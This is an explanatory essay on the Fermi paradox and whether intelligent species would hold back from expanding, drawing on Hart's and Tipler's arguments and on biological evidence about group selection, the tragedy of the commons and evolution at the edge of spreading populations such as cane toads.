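# Would intelligent species restrain their own expansion, and how typical is the human mind?

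## What would restraint in expansion mean, and why is it disputed?

Astronomers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence have argued for half a century over whether intelligent beings would keep spreading for as long as they could. The Galaxy is some ten billion years old and holds on the order of a hundred billion stars, so one might expect other civilizations (populations of intelligent beings, or of their artificial successors, with advanced technology) to have arisen long before ours and spread from star to star. Nobody has found any sign of them. The argument starts from this conflict, known as the Fermi paradox. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) still describes it as largely unresolved.

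Writers disagree about how likely it is that advanced beings exist but hold back from expanding. In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson observes that life on Earth has so far filled every ecological niche (a way of making a living in a particular environment) it could. He expects at least some of our descendants to do the same with planets, stars and galaxies. In *Against the Empire* (2008), the astronomer Milan Ćirković expects advanced beings to outgrow the urge to expand and concentrate on using a small region well. Carl Sagan and William Newman had already made a case for restraint in 1983.

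According to *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray, 2016), Fermi had little to do with the argument that carries his name. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 and apparently never published on the subject. Herbert York, who was at the table, remembered him then suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that technological civilizations might not last long enough to achieve it. Someone else published the argument in 1975, and the phrase "Fermi's paradox" seems to have first appeared in print in 1977.

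### Hart's argument and Tipler's probes

That somebody was the astronomer Michael Hart. The reasoning of Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, runs as follows:

1. There are no intelligent beings from space on Earth now. Hart labels this observation Fact A.
2. If there were intelligent beings elsewhere in the Galaxy, they would sooner or later have achieved space travel and colonized the Galaxy, "as we have explored and colonized the Earth".
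3. They would have had ample time to get here.
4. So they do not exist.

The third step rests on a short calculation. Suppose that a species sends expeditions to the hundred nearest stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and that each colony later sends out expeditions of its own. Without pauses, the frontier is roughly a sphere whose radius grows by one light-year every ten years, and it crosses most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If the colonists stop between voyages for about as long as a voyage takes, the time doubles but is still under 2 million years, or one five-thousandth of the Galaxy's age. The argument holds even if expansion is much slower than Hart estimated. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, give a range of 1 to 100 million years, and even the top of that range is about one per cent of the Galaxy's age.

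Hart then argued against the rival explanations of Fact A. One is that interstellar travel is not feasible. Hart replied that a ship travelling at a tenth of light speed could reach Sirius in 88 years, with several generations living aboard, and that with nuclear fusion it would need to set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel. Another is that all other species started too recently to have arrived. In that case, the first starfaring species took about 10 billion years to appear and the next one, ours, followed less than 2 million years later, which Hart thought too unlikely a coincidence. A third is that visitors came long ago and left, but this does not explain why nobody else came and stayed.

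Hart classes restraint as a sociological explanation, one in which extraterrestrials could have come to Earth but chose not to. He objects that such an explanation works only if it holds for every species in the Galaxy at every time. For example, if the inhabitants of a planet of Vega cared only for spiritual contemplation in 600,000 BC, they might have felt differently a thousand years later. Even if they never changed, their indifference would not explain why the inhabitants of Procyon, Sirius or Altair stayed away. Later writers call the assumption of such uniformity the "monocultural fallacy", a term that *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) credits to Wright and colleagues in 2014.

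The physicist Frank Tipler made the coverage problem worse in 1980 by replacing colonists with self-copying probes. Tipler (2007) restates the argument in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, imagining a computer of human-level intelligence that can copy itself, mounted on a rocket no better than present ones. It reaches the nearest star after 40,000 years, builds several copies of itself from asteroid material and sends them on. Every star system in the Galaxy has a probe within 100 million years (his 1980 paper said less than 300 million), or within a few million if the probes travel at a tenth of light speed. The senders have to build only one probe, whereas in Hart's version a species had to keep founding colonies. A single launch by one species at any time in the past would therefore be enough.

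Neither version is a proof. Gray lists the unstated assumptions behind "colonizing the galaxy": that interstellar travel is feasible, that the Galaxy would fill quickly, that the Earth would be among the colonized worlds, and that colonization would then last for millions or billions of years. The physicist Claudius Gros, in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, objects to a further assumption, that a civilization dedicated to spreading will stay so forever. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) grants that one expanding civilization is enough for the argument, but calls the conclusion flawed because people have barely looked for probes or traces of visits. This last objection is stronger against Tipler's probes, which could be small and quiet, than against Hart's settlers, who would be hard to miss.

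The absence of radio signals is a separate and weaker puzzle. Spahn and Teufl modeled life on each habitable planet as advancing or falling back at random between stages, and estimated the probability that Earth would have picked up a signal in the roughly 65 years it had been able to. The median probability stayed below 0.42 over a wide range of assumptions, and below 0.06 when they assumed that other planets need about as long as Earth did, 4.5 billion years, to reach the same point. Radio silence would therefore not be very surprising. Their model leaves out colonization, so it does not explain Fact A.

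### What counts as restraint, and what counts as expansion

Restraint means taking less of a resource or territory than one could, but people use the word loosely. For example, villagers who fish a lake might bring their boats in early for three different reasons. They might have an evolved disposition to take less, so that they lose interest in fishing once they have eaten, even if plenty of fish remain. They might want more fish, but their society might make and enforce a rule against taking them, such as a quota backed by fines. Or they might have fished until too few were left to be worth catching. An observer would see the boats come in early in all three cases, but the third is not restraint, because shortage forced the villagers to stop.

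Restraint could come from a disposition not to expand or from a rule against expanding. A disposition lasts as long as a species' inherited make-up does, while a rule lasts as long as somebody can enforce it. Enforcement would be difficult over interstellar distances, and Tipler thinks the speed of light rules out a government of galactic reach. Hart considered both kinds of restraint. He allowed, for the sake of argument, that his hypothetical aliens, the Vegans, might have a social order that never changes or a basic psychology that never takes to space travel.

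Some well-known proposals combine restraint with other explanations for limited expansion. Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest that exponential growth cannot last, because consumption that grows faster than production eventually exhausts its resources. They suggest that civilizations elsewhere have therefore either switched to slower growth or collapsed. The switch may be restraint if a disposition or a rule caused it before shortages did, but collapse is not. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) reasonably argues that colonizers would need a motive, with benefits that outweigh the effort and risks. But a species that stays home only because the trip isn't worthwhile would leave as soon as it became so, and it makes little sense to credit that species with restraint. Ćirković's compact civilization, which he calls the "city-state" in contrast to the "empire-state", is partly restrained, since it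 accepts some limits willingly. It also has a practical reason to stay small, because delays and noise in communication make a larger domain less efficient.

Expansion can mean growth in territory, in numbers or in resources used. If a couple whose three children have left home move from a city flat to a farmhouse with two hectares of land, their household's territory has grown, but its numbers have fallen from five to two. Its use of resources could rise or fall, because it needs less food but more heating oil. Haqq-Misra and Baum, who draw much the same distinction, add that in human history growth in one tends to cause growth in the others, because shortage drives migration, and migration into empty country produces a surplus that lets the population grow.

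A civilization's territory and its use of resources could grow independently among the stars. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes a civilization that spreads over many systems but uses only a small fraction of what each one offers, so its territory grows while its use of resources hardly does. Ćirković's city-state, by contrast, may use all the energy of its home system and settle nowhere else. The Fermi paradox is mainly about territory, so a civilization could use enormous amounts of energy at home and still give Hart no reason to expect it here.

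### Natural selection and the tragedy of the commons

Two mechanisms recur on both sides of the dispute. The first is natural selection. Offspring inherit some of the differences between individuals in a population, and some of these inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Variants that leave more offspring become more common without anyone intending it. Suppose that one hare in a hundred has a thicker coat, that its young inherit the coat, and that thick-coated hares leave 11 surviving young for every 10 that the others leave. After about 48 generations, half of the hares have thick coats. Tipler notes that selection operates within an animal's lifetime and cannot favor genes because they will be useful in the far future.

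Hanson applies this to empty niches. Only a few individuals need to try one, even if all the rest are uninterested, and a mutation that encourages the attempt can bring a large reproductive advantage. Much of the dispute is over how long natural selection will continue to operate. Ćirković accepts Hanson's mechanism but argues that filling niches is a consequence of natural selection rather than an intrinsic property of life or intelligence, so it may stop in beings that no longer reproduce biologically. The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio make a similar argument in Scientific American. They expect electronic successors to evolve without natural selection and see no need for that evolution to be aggressive.

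The other mechanism is the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource because each user gains from taking more while all of them share the loss. For example, ten herders each graze ten cows on a shared pasture, and each cow gives 20 litres of milk a day. Every extra cow leaves less grass for the rest and lowers the yield of each cow by 0.2 litres. A herder who adds an eleventh cow gains 17.8 litres a day, because 11 cows at 19.8 litres give 217.8 litres instead of 200. The other nine herders lose 2 litres each, or 18 in total, so the pasture's total yield falls by 0.2 litres.

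The other herders can make the same calculation. If all ten go up to fifteen cows, the yield falls to 10 litres a cow, and each herder gets 150 litres instead of 200. Even then, a herder who added a sixteenth cow would increase his milk from 150 litres to 156.8. A herder who alone keeps to ten cows does worst, getting 110 litres while the others get 165. A rule changes this if somebody enforces it. With a fine of 20 litres a day, the eleventh cow would have left its owner with less milk from the start.

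The herders' logic also applies to animals that don't calculate. If surviving offspring take the place of litres, and heritable appetite takes the place of the decision to buy a cow, greedier variants would become more common relative to sparing ones. Only field and laboratory evidence can settle whether real animals live under such conditions.

### Why the human mind comes into it

Nobody has observed a technological civilization other than our own, and Hart used this against his opponents. He wrote that no evidence could support a theory that most civilizations hold back, because the only evidence comes from a species that has colonized every part of the globe it could. He added that he did not mean this as proof that extraterrestrials must behave as we have. Still, the second step of his argument seems plausible because of the comparison with human colonization.

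Others rely more heavily on the human example. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, argues that because humans are developing self-replicating machines and are not special, any technological species would do the same. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) uses "human nature and history" to predict what a technological species would do after passing near a living planet. Hanson cites imperial China to show that one group's refusal to expand does not stop the rest. China closed itself to exploration for a time, and European competitors explored instead.

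The case for restraint also draws on human history, but uses different examples. Haqq-Misra and Baum point to the !Kung San of the Kalahari, an intelligent people whose population does not grow exponentially. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* contrasts countless city-states, from ancient Greece to the Maya, with no more than two dozen empires, though it also expresses doubt that anything in human history resembles the usual path of an advanced civilization. Even Tipler, who complains of the habit of imposing human perspectives on the universe, relies on a familiar human motive when he assumes that survival will matter to every intelligent species, an assumption he calls Darwinian.

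That adjective points to a way of relying less on the human example. If the tendency to spread follows from natural selection, then bacteria and grasses are as much evidence for it as people are, and human peculiarities matter less. But selection creates at most a pressure to spread. How a species with foresight, laws and rockets responds to that pressure depends on its psychology, and humans are the only example we have. The two forecasts require humans to be typical to different degrees. Hart and Tipler need only one other species, at some time in the Galaxy's history, to have acted as humans did in the colonizing part of their record, whereas restraint explains Fact A only if every species able to come here acted as humans did in the sparing part. The probability of either depends on how much of human ambition and self-control would also appear in a mind with a different ancestry.

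## Does natural selection make animals hold back from overusing what they live on?

In 1962 the British zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards argued that animals have evolved to limit their own breeding, and that this protects their food supply. Sinervo (1997), in *Levels of Selection*, summarizes the argument, which depends on whole groups surviving or dying out. Suppose that some foxes live on a hill and others in the next valley. The hill foxes raise as many cubs as they can, eat all the rabbits and starve. The valley foxes raise fewer cubs than they could feed, so their rabbits last, and some of these foxes' descendants later settle the empty hill. If young foxes inherit the tendency to have few cubs, it spreads with them, even though it never helped any one fox leave more young than its neighbors. Biologists call this group selection, meaning natural selection that happens because some groups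 survive or reproduce more than others.

The evolutionary biologists George Williams and John Maynard Smith attacked the idea within a few years. Their main objection was that any fox in the valley can eat the rabbits that restrained foxes spare. Suppose that a restrained pair raises two cubs a year and a mutant pair raises four. The four cubs eat the spared rabbits and inherit the tendency to have large litters. Foxes that have large litters therefore make up a larger share of each generation, even while the valley as a whole is still doing better than the hill. This restraint is not what Maynard Smith and George Price later called an evolutionarily stable strategy, because a mutant that lacks it can spread through a population in which every fox practices it.

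Group selection also tends to work more slowly than selection among individuals, because foxes breed every year while a population of foxes may last for centuries. A greedy variant with the same advantage as the thick-coated hares in the earlier example would spread from one in a hundred of the valley's foxes to half of them in about 48 generations. Group selection could prevent this only if greedy populations starved and restrained ones resettled their land even faster. Sinervo concludes that group selection is possible but that natural populations rarely meet its requirements.

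Animals often have fewer young than they physically could, but selection on individuals can explain this without any benefit to the group. Yudkowsky's essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007) gives the example of laying four big eggs instead of eight small ones. If three in four of the big eggs produce surviving young, but only one in four of the small ones do, a bird that lays four leaves three young and a bird that lays eight leaves two. The smaller clutch doesn't spare the food supply, because more young survive and need food. Williams's general rule for such cases, quoted in Goodnight's *Multilevel selection* (2005), is to assume that the simplest form of natural selection is enough unless the evidence clearly shows that it isn't.

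### When can restraint spread?

Restraint can spread against individual selection only if its benefits go to restrained animals more often than to greedy ones. Yudkowsky states the condition as

C/B < F_ST

C is the share of its fitness that an animal loses by holding back, where fitness is the number of surviving young it can expect to leave. B is the benefit to its neighbors, measured the same way, where neighbors are any animals that gain from the restraint. F_ST measures how much the groups differ in their mix of restrained and greedy animals. It is 0 if every group has the same mix and 1 if each group contains only one kind. F_ST can also measure how closely neighbors are related, and in that form the condition is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives.

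Suppose half the animals in a large population are restrained, making up 61% of the members in half of the groups and 39% in the other half. Because most restrained animals live in the first kind of group, on average about 52.4% of their neighbors are also restrained, compared with 47.6% of a greedy animal's neighbors. This gap of about 5 percentage points corresponds to an F_ST of about 0.05.

Suppose restraint lowers an animal's fitness by 3%, and let B be the fitness an animal gains from having only restrained neighbors instead of only greedy ones. A restrained animal has more restrained neighbors than a greedy one does, so it receives an extra 5% of B. Restraint spreads only if this extra gain is larger than the 3% loss, which requires B to exceed 60%. The rest of the benefit reaches both kinds of animals equally, so it doesn't help restraint spread, however much it helps the group.

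A computer simulation that Yudkowsky describes shows roughly how narrow the conditions for altruism are. Altruists, animals that pay a cost to help others, lose 3% of their fitness, and a group consisting only of altruists is twice as fit as a group without any. Each group has 25 members, and newcomers from other groups replace 20% of the animals that die. Under these conditions, both types persist. If the groups have 50 members, or if the cost is 6%, the selfish type takes over completely. If the benefit is half as large, the selfish type takes over completely or almost completely. Each change makes the condition about twice as hard to meet. Larger groups resemble one another more, which lowers F_ST, and the other two changes double C/B. Once the cost exceeds 10%, altruism needs groups as small as about five.

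Yudkowsky doubts that foxes ever lived under such conditions. He says observation settled the dispute more than mathematics did, because the predators in question turned out not to restrain their breeding, though he says he has forgotten which species they were. The calculation is better evidence than his recollection, but it doesn't show whether some other animal has the small, separate groups that foxes lack.

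### Wade's flour beetles

In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), the biologist Michael Wade imposed strong group selection on separate populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. Every 37 days, he founded the next set of populations from those with the most adults in one treatment and from those with the fewest in another. He also kept a control series without selection between populations, to find out what selection among the beetles within each population would do by itself.

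Wade's design helped group selection by keeping the descendants of each successful population together, so that differences between populations could build up. Goodnight explains that earlier models had assumed that the members of all the successful groups mix before they form new ones, which wipes out those differences in every generation.

The populations changed within a few generations, and at times the selected ones differed from the controls by over 200%. The controls also fell, from over 200 adults to near 50, although nobody had selected them for small size. Wade attributed this fall to selection within the populations. On this account, competition among the beetles had cut their numbers to about a quarter, so a small population was not evidence of restraint, and selection for large populations had to work against the effect of competition.

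Yudkowsky made the experiment famous outside biology. In his retelling, when Wade selected for small populations, the adult beetles responded by eating eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than by breeding less. Cannibalism accounted for part of the result, but the paper also names fecundity (the number of eggs a female lays), development time and body weight among the traits involved. Lower fecundity would come fairly close to the restraint Wynne-Edwards had in mind, so the result is less one-sided than Yudkowsky makes it.

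His main point still holds, because Wade chose populations by counting adults, and the count is equally low whether beetles have fewer young of their own or eat the young of others. The experiment removed the objection to Wynne-Edwards that group selection is too weak to matter. But it raised a new objection, that even where selection between groups overcomes selection within them, it may favor some way of keeping numbers down other than restraint.

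### Restraint in viruses and mice

Some viruses evolve restraint. A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that multiplies inside a bacterium and then breaks out, killing it. *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology* (Rankin, Bargum and Kokko, 2007) gives phages as one example of a tragedy of the commons, because phages that kill too readily can destroy the bacteria they live on. It cites a 2006 experiment in which Benjamin Kerr and colleagues spread the gut bacterium *E. coli* and the phage T4 over a large network of small subpopulations. The phages and bacteria could migrate only locally in one treatment and anywhere in the network in the other.

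Under unrestricted migration, the phages evolved to enter and leave their hosts quickly. Kerr and colleagues called this type rapacious. Under local migration, a prudent type dominated, which was less infectious and did less damage. Rapacious phages displace prudent ones in the same subpopulation, but when each type is alone, the rapacious type produces fewer phages because it soon kills off its supply of bacteria.

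The pattern of migration was enough to determine which type won. A rapacious phage that can travel anywhere keeps reaching fresh bacteria, so it doesn't suffer from having used up the previous ones. If it can reach only nearby subpopulations, it tends to run out of bacteria, and prudent phages persist in the places it cannot reach. In later work on T4, mutations in a single gene were enough to make the phage rapacious. A single mutation can therefore produce the cheater that Williams and Maynard Smith worried about, and restraint persists only as long as something keeps removing such cheaters.

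A similar change took place outdoors after the Australian authorities released the myxoma virus in 1950 to reduce the country's enormous population of European rabbits. At first the virus killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but within a few years the virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues found that less deadly strains had become the most common. Mosquitoes pick the virus up from the skin of living rabbits, so a strain that kills its rabbit within two weeks has less time to spread than one that leaves the rabbit alive and infectious for longer. The common strains still killed well over half of the rabbits they infected. Selection had reduced the damage only to the level at which the virus spread best.

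In models described by Lively (2009), close relatedness among the parasites in a host can make them either less or more harmful. In a model by Steven Frank, adding more unrelated strains to a host selects for parasites that multiply faster, as one would expect when a resource is shared. But some parasites cooperate to make substances that all of them use, and cheaters can use these without making any. An infection full of cheaters exploits the host less well, so closer relatedness, which favors cooperation, can make such parasites more harmful. Cooperation within a group may increase what the group takes from its surroundings, so it does not necessarily lead to restraint.

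House mice provide a natural case in which the death of whole groups holds back a harmful gene. Sinervo describes a gene variant, known as t, that some mice carry. A male with one copy passes it on in 85 to 95% of his sperm instead of half, which should make it spread quickly, but a male with two copies is sterile. The geneticist Richard Lewontin calculated that these two effects should balance at a frequency of 70%, but the observed frequency was only 36%.

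The difference comes from the way the mice live. A group usually has two males and a few females, so chance alone often brings two sterile males together. The group then leaves no young and dies out within a generation, along with all its copies of t. This example doesn't concern food, but the mice meet Wynne-Edwards's requirements much better than foxes do, because their groups are so small and die out so quickly.

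### Kinship, policing and diminishing returns

Many organisms avoid the tragedy of the commons even though they cannot plan or negotiate. Biologists most often explain this by kinship. An animal that overuses a patch it shares with its brothers and sisters takes food from relatives that share many of its genes. According to Rankin and colleagues, selection favors restraint if animals interact mostly with close relatives but compete for resources with the population as a whole. Without that wider competition, the relatives' young would only crowd one another out, and sparing food for them would gain the family nothing.

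Tiger salamander larvae sometimes eat one another, and they hold back from this food only when it is a relative. The biologist David Pfennig raised larvae in tubs with full siblings, half-siblings or unrelated larvae. Sinervo reports that cannibalism was least likely among full siblings and far more likely among unrelated larvae than among half-siblings.

Policing works without any such preference. In many insect colonies, workers eat eggs that other workers lay, so a worker gains little by breeding for herself instead of working for the colony. This is the closest thing in nature to the fines in the fishing village of the previous section. Enforcement is hard to sustain if punishing harms the punisher, because each animal then does better by leaving the job to others. Somebody would have to punish those who fail to punish, which raises the same problem again. Rankin and colleagues point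 out that policing workers avoid this problem because eating an egg does not harm them.

Diminishing returns are a simpler cause of restraint. Rankin and colleagues give the example of an animal whose territory is so large that it cannot move fast enough to collect all the food there, so more land adds almost nothing to the number of its young. Selection then stops favoring larger territories, although no animal has given anything up for the group. The same reasoning applies to vampire bats, which share blood with hungry companions. A bat that has just fed gains little from keeping the rest of its meal, whereas a starving one gains a great deal from receiving it. This restraint is stable because a cheater gains nothing by breaking it, but it lasts only as long as the surplus stays useless. If an animal found a way to turn more land into more young, selection would favor larger territories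 again.

### Selection toward extinction

Often these mechanisms work only in part. Rankin and colleagues call the result a component tragedy if competition leaves everybody worse off but the resource survives, and a collapsing tragedy if competition destroys the resource. A forest is an example of a component tragedy. If every tree in a stand grows from ten meters to twenty, the trees receive the same light as before, but they have put resources into trunks that could have gone into seeds. Any tree that stayed at ten meters would be shaded by the others, so selection keeps them all tall.

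Natural selection can drive a population of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* to extinction. The cells join to build a structure that releases spores, and only some of them become spores. Certain mutants contribute nothing to the rest of the structure and produce more spores than the normal type, so they spread until too few cooperating cells remain to build anything, and the population dies out. Biologists call this evolutionary suicide. It happens because selection favors whichever of the current variants leaves more descendants, even if the spread of that variant will later wipe out the population.

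Nobody knows how often this happens in nature because, as Rankin and colleagues point out, a collapse tends to destroy the population one would have to study. The survivors are a biased sample. Populations without defenses against common kinds of cheaters have already died out, so the living ones are likely to have such defenses, and a biologist who studies only them will underestimate how strongly selection favors overuse.

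The same sorting may happen among whole species. In *For the Good of the Species*, Turchin discusses a study by Maria João Fernandes Martins and colleagues of 93 fossil species of ostracods, small shelled crustaceans that lived in what is now Mississippi between 84 and 66 million years ago. The shape of the shells shows how much the males invested in competing for mates. The species with the most intense competition were ten times as likely to go extinct as those with the least.

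A comment on the forum post *Group selection update* explains why biologists find selection among species less controversial than selection among groups. Animals that move between groups carry their genes with them and so undo the effect of selection, but species exchange few genes or none. Turchin's claim that Wynne-Edwards would feel vindicated by the ostracods goes too far, because the study concerns competition for mates, not food. Extinction also removes greedy species only after greed has evolved, and a greedier variant that arises within a surviving species still spreads.

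### What the modern defense restores

Group selection has many defenders today. They prefer the term multilevel selection, meaning selection that acts on individuals and groups at the same time. Their favorite evidence is an experiment on hens. In Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson describes how the animal breeder William Muir tried to increase egg production in two ways. When Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage, production fell. The best layers had done well by suppressing their cage-mates, and after six generations the hens were attacking and killing one another. When he bred from all the hens in the most productive cages, production rose by 160% in six generations. Deaths from pecking fell from 68% in the early generations to under 9% in the sixth, according to Indiana University's *IU biologist's landmark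 research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026).

Critics reply that the hens in each cage were sisters, so what was called group selection was really selection for helping kin. Wilson answers that the hens were sisters in both treatments, so kinship cannot explain the difference between the results. He agrees that kinship helped, because grouping hens by family put aggressive hens together in some cages and peaceful ones in others, which increased the differences between cages that selection could act on. The two sides are then describing the same process in different terms, since kinship is one way of raising F_ST, and the experiment cannot settle which terms to use.

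Goodnight has a more substantial argument. He lists a dozen laboratory studies of group selection, all of which found a response, and says that the responses were always larger than the classic models would suggest. Those models treat each gene as having a fixed effect on its carrier. In one of his own experiments, Goodnight selected communities of two species of flour beetles for traits such as population size. The response in population size disappeared when he separated the species, and it did not return when he paired one selected species with an unselected strain of the other. The response had depended on how the two selected populations affected each other, which selection on individuals cannot act on. He concludes that altruism can evolve even when selection for selfishness is stronger, if differences between groups are inherited more faithfully than differences between individuals.

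The largest survey so far is by Marín, Clark and colleagues (2026), including Wade, who ran the beetle experiment. They searched almost 3,000 articles and found 280 studies with evidence for selection at more than one level, 100 of them in natural settings. This is enough evidence to reject the view that selection acts only on individuals. The survey does not show how often selection between groups prevails, because it counted only studies that found such selection. Marín, Clark and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers who found no effect may not have published their results.

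None of this shows that Wynne-Edwards's original claim was right. Goodnight, a firm defender of group selection, counts the attempt to explain self-regulated population size among group selection's "dismal failures". Turchin calls the old version naive because it explained a trait by its effect on the group and neglected its effect on the individuals who had it. He tends to agree with the critics that group selection on genes is uncommon in nature today, though he thinks it was important in the origin of many-celled organisms and insect colonies. The defenders have restored the possibility that restraint evolves under the right conditions, but they have not shown that a typical animal lives under those conditions.

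The conditions follow from C/B < F_ST. Groups have to be small, because small groups differ more by chance, just as ten coin tosses often give seven heads but a thousand almost never give seven hundred. There must be little migration between groups, because it makes them alike again, as it did with Kerr's phages. The harm from overuse also has to come quickly, while the animals that suffer it are still mostly the ones that caused it. A phage that wipes out its bacteria runs out of hosts almost at once. Deer that thin out their forest by 1% per generation leave the damage to the deer living there a century later, and by then those that overeat may have replaced the rest.

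## What does spreading into new territory select for?

An animal at the edge of a spreading population can often escape the harm of overusing its land, because the land ahead is empty. Like Kerr's phages under unrestricted migration, it can use up one patch and move on to the next. Animals at the edge also tend to differ from those in the interior, because only some animals could reach the edge.

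### How the best dispersers gather at the edge

Suppose toads start to spread down a long valley that has never had any. After a year, the furthest few kilometers hold only the toads that traveled furthest. These toads can mate only with one another, so their young inherit a tendency to travel from both parents, and the best travelers among the young lead the next year's advance. Biologists call this spatial sorting. Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011), in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*, compare it to a race between rowing boats with random crews. The leading boats tend to have more of the skilled rowers. If the organizers stop the race from time to time and swap rowers between neighboring boats, some of the new crews at the front will have even more of the skilled rowers, although nobody has learned to row better.

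Unlike natural selection, spatial sorting can make a gene variant common at the edge of an expanding population even if the variant doesn't help its carriers survive or have more young. Shine and colleagues showed this in a simulation where an animal's tendency to disperse had no effect on its number of offspring. In a population that stayed in place, selection did not favor dispersal over 500 generations, but in a spreading population, variants for high dispersal were common at the front after 100 generations.

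Natural selection operates at the edge too, and it favors fast reproduction. In a crowded interior, a pair that raises more young may gain nothing, because the extra young may go hungry. At the edge, competitors are few, so most of the extra young find food, and animals that breed early and often leave many more descendants. Biologists call this r-selection, after the symbol for the growth rate of an uncrowded population.

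### Fisher's formula for the speed of spread

The geneticist Ronald Fisher worked out in 1937 how fast an advantageous gene would spread across a region, and John Skellam later applied the same mathematics to whole populations. The front advances at the speed

v = 2√(rD)

Here r is the growth rate per head where there is no crowding, and D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly animals that wander at random spread out from their starting point. If r is 0.25 per year, an uncrowded population grows by about 28% a year. If D is 100 square kilometers per year, the front advances by 2√25, or 10 kilometers a year. Quadrupling D to 400 doubles the speed to 2√100, or 20 kilometers a year. D is proportional to the square of the distance that animals travel, so it quadruples if every animal goes twice as far.

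The formula does not include the density of the interior. A population that kept its numbers at half what the land could feed would advance just as fast as one that filled the land, as long as both grew equally fast where there was plenty of room. Restraint in the interior therefore does not by itself slow the front.

If r and D stay constant, the front advances at a constant speed. *A Toad More Traveled* (Urban, Phillips and colleagues, 2008) cites the muskrat in Europe and the coypu in Britain as invasions that fit this prediction well. But if spatial sorting raises D, or natural selection raises r, the front should accelerate.

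### Cane toads in Australia

In 1935 Australians released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles in their sugar cane. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* (2025) reports no evidence that the toads reduced the number of beetles. Urban and colleagues reconstructed the toads' spread from 1,911 dated records. The front moved 10 to 15 kilometers a year along the east coast at first, then up to 30 along the Gulf of Carpentaria, and finally up to 60 in the west of the Northern Territory. By Fisher's formula, going from 15 to 60 kilometers a year without faster breeding would require the diffusion coefficient, D, to increase 16-fold, so each toad would have to travel four times as far in the same time.

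Toads at the front do travel much further. Shine, Alford and colleagues (2021), in *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads*, combined 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads and found that the average distance traveled rose from about 20 meters a day to about 200 as the toads crossed tropical Australia. The change must have been at the front, rather than a slowdown among the toads left behind, because toads in French Guiana, where the species is native, are also fairly sedentary. The toads seem to have first stopped returning to the same shelter after each night's outing, and only later begun to travel further in a night.

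Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues, in *Locomotor performance in an invasive species*, found that toads from the invasion front have more endurance than those from long-settled areas, but are no faster. Toads from the front also move more often and follow straighter paths. Hudson, McCurry and colleagues (2016) report in *Constructing an Invasion Machine* that the offspring of these toads inherit the rapid dispersal, so it is not just a response to their surroundings. There is also evidence of r-selection. *The evolution of growth rates on an expanding range edge* (2009) found that tadpoles and young toads from the front grew about 30% faster than those from older populations under the same conditions, which lets them reach breeding size sooner.

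The changes in the toads' endurance and behavior are better evidence for spatial sorting than the changes in their legs. Biologists first noticed that long-legged toads were unusually common at the front, which looked like a result of spatial sorting. But *It is lonely at the front* describes a decrease in leg length, relative to body size, over much of the invasion, and an increase only among the toads in the lead. Long legs help a toad leap away from a predator, but they may be poorly suited to traveling slowly over rough ground for weeks.

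Some of the acceleration may not be due to evolution. Urban and colleagues found that toads spread faster in hot, low-lying regions with many roads. These factors accounted for 73% of the variation in speed, but nearly all of that overlapped with differences between regions. The front reached the hot northwest late, after decades in which the toads could have evolved, so we cannot tell from a map of its speed how much of the acceleration came from favorable conditions and how much from faster toads. The inherited differences show that evolution contributed, but not how much.

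### Experiments that switch evolution off

To measure the effect of evolution, researchers need many invasions under the same conditions, including some in which the population cannot evolve in the usual way. Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, did this with bean beetles. Each invasion ran along a row of 144 dishes of black-eyed peas, joined by short tubes. Each generation had two hours to move between dishes before laying eggs. In nine invasions, the beetles bred where they had stopped. In the other nine, the researchers mixed all the beetles after they had moved and put them back at random, keeping the number of males and females in each dish the same. This left the front in the same place, but the beetles there were no longer the best dispersers.

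After ten generations, the invasions with spatial sorting had spread 8.9% farther on average than those without it. Their descendants also dispersed farther but did not reproduce faster. The variance in speed between invasions was 41 times as high with sorting, so the typical deviation from the average was more than six times as large. The two slowest invasions both had sorting.

Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, used a similar design with 60 populations of flour beetles, the species in Wade's experiment. After eight generations, the populations with sorting were spreading 6% faster than the shuffled populations, and the variance in distance was almost twice as large. At low density, beetles from the edge dispersed 92% more than beetles from the interior, partly because the interior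 had lost some of its best dispersers. They dispersed about 35% more than beetles from the shuffled populations, with a wide margin of error. The growth rate at the edge was 9.9% lower than in the shuffled populations. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues put the changes in r and D into a formula for the speed of spread and got a maximum increase of 13%, which is consistent with the 6% they observed.

Both teams suspect that chance explains much of the variability. In the bean beetle experiment, one or two individuals often founded the population in the leading dish. Any gene variants those beetles carried could become common in all the populations descended from them, even if useless or harmful. Biologists call this gene surfing. An invasion that starts slowly with a few poor dispersers might therefore stay slow for several generations. *Evolution is more repeatable in the introduction than range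 expansion phase* reports similar unpredictability in flour beetles, whose evolution varied more between populations during spread than when they were first settling in.

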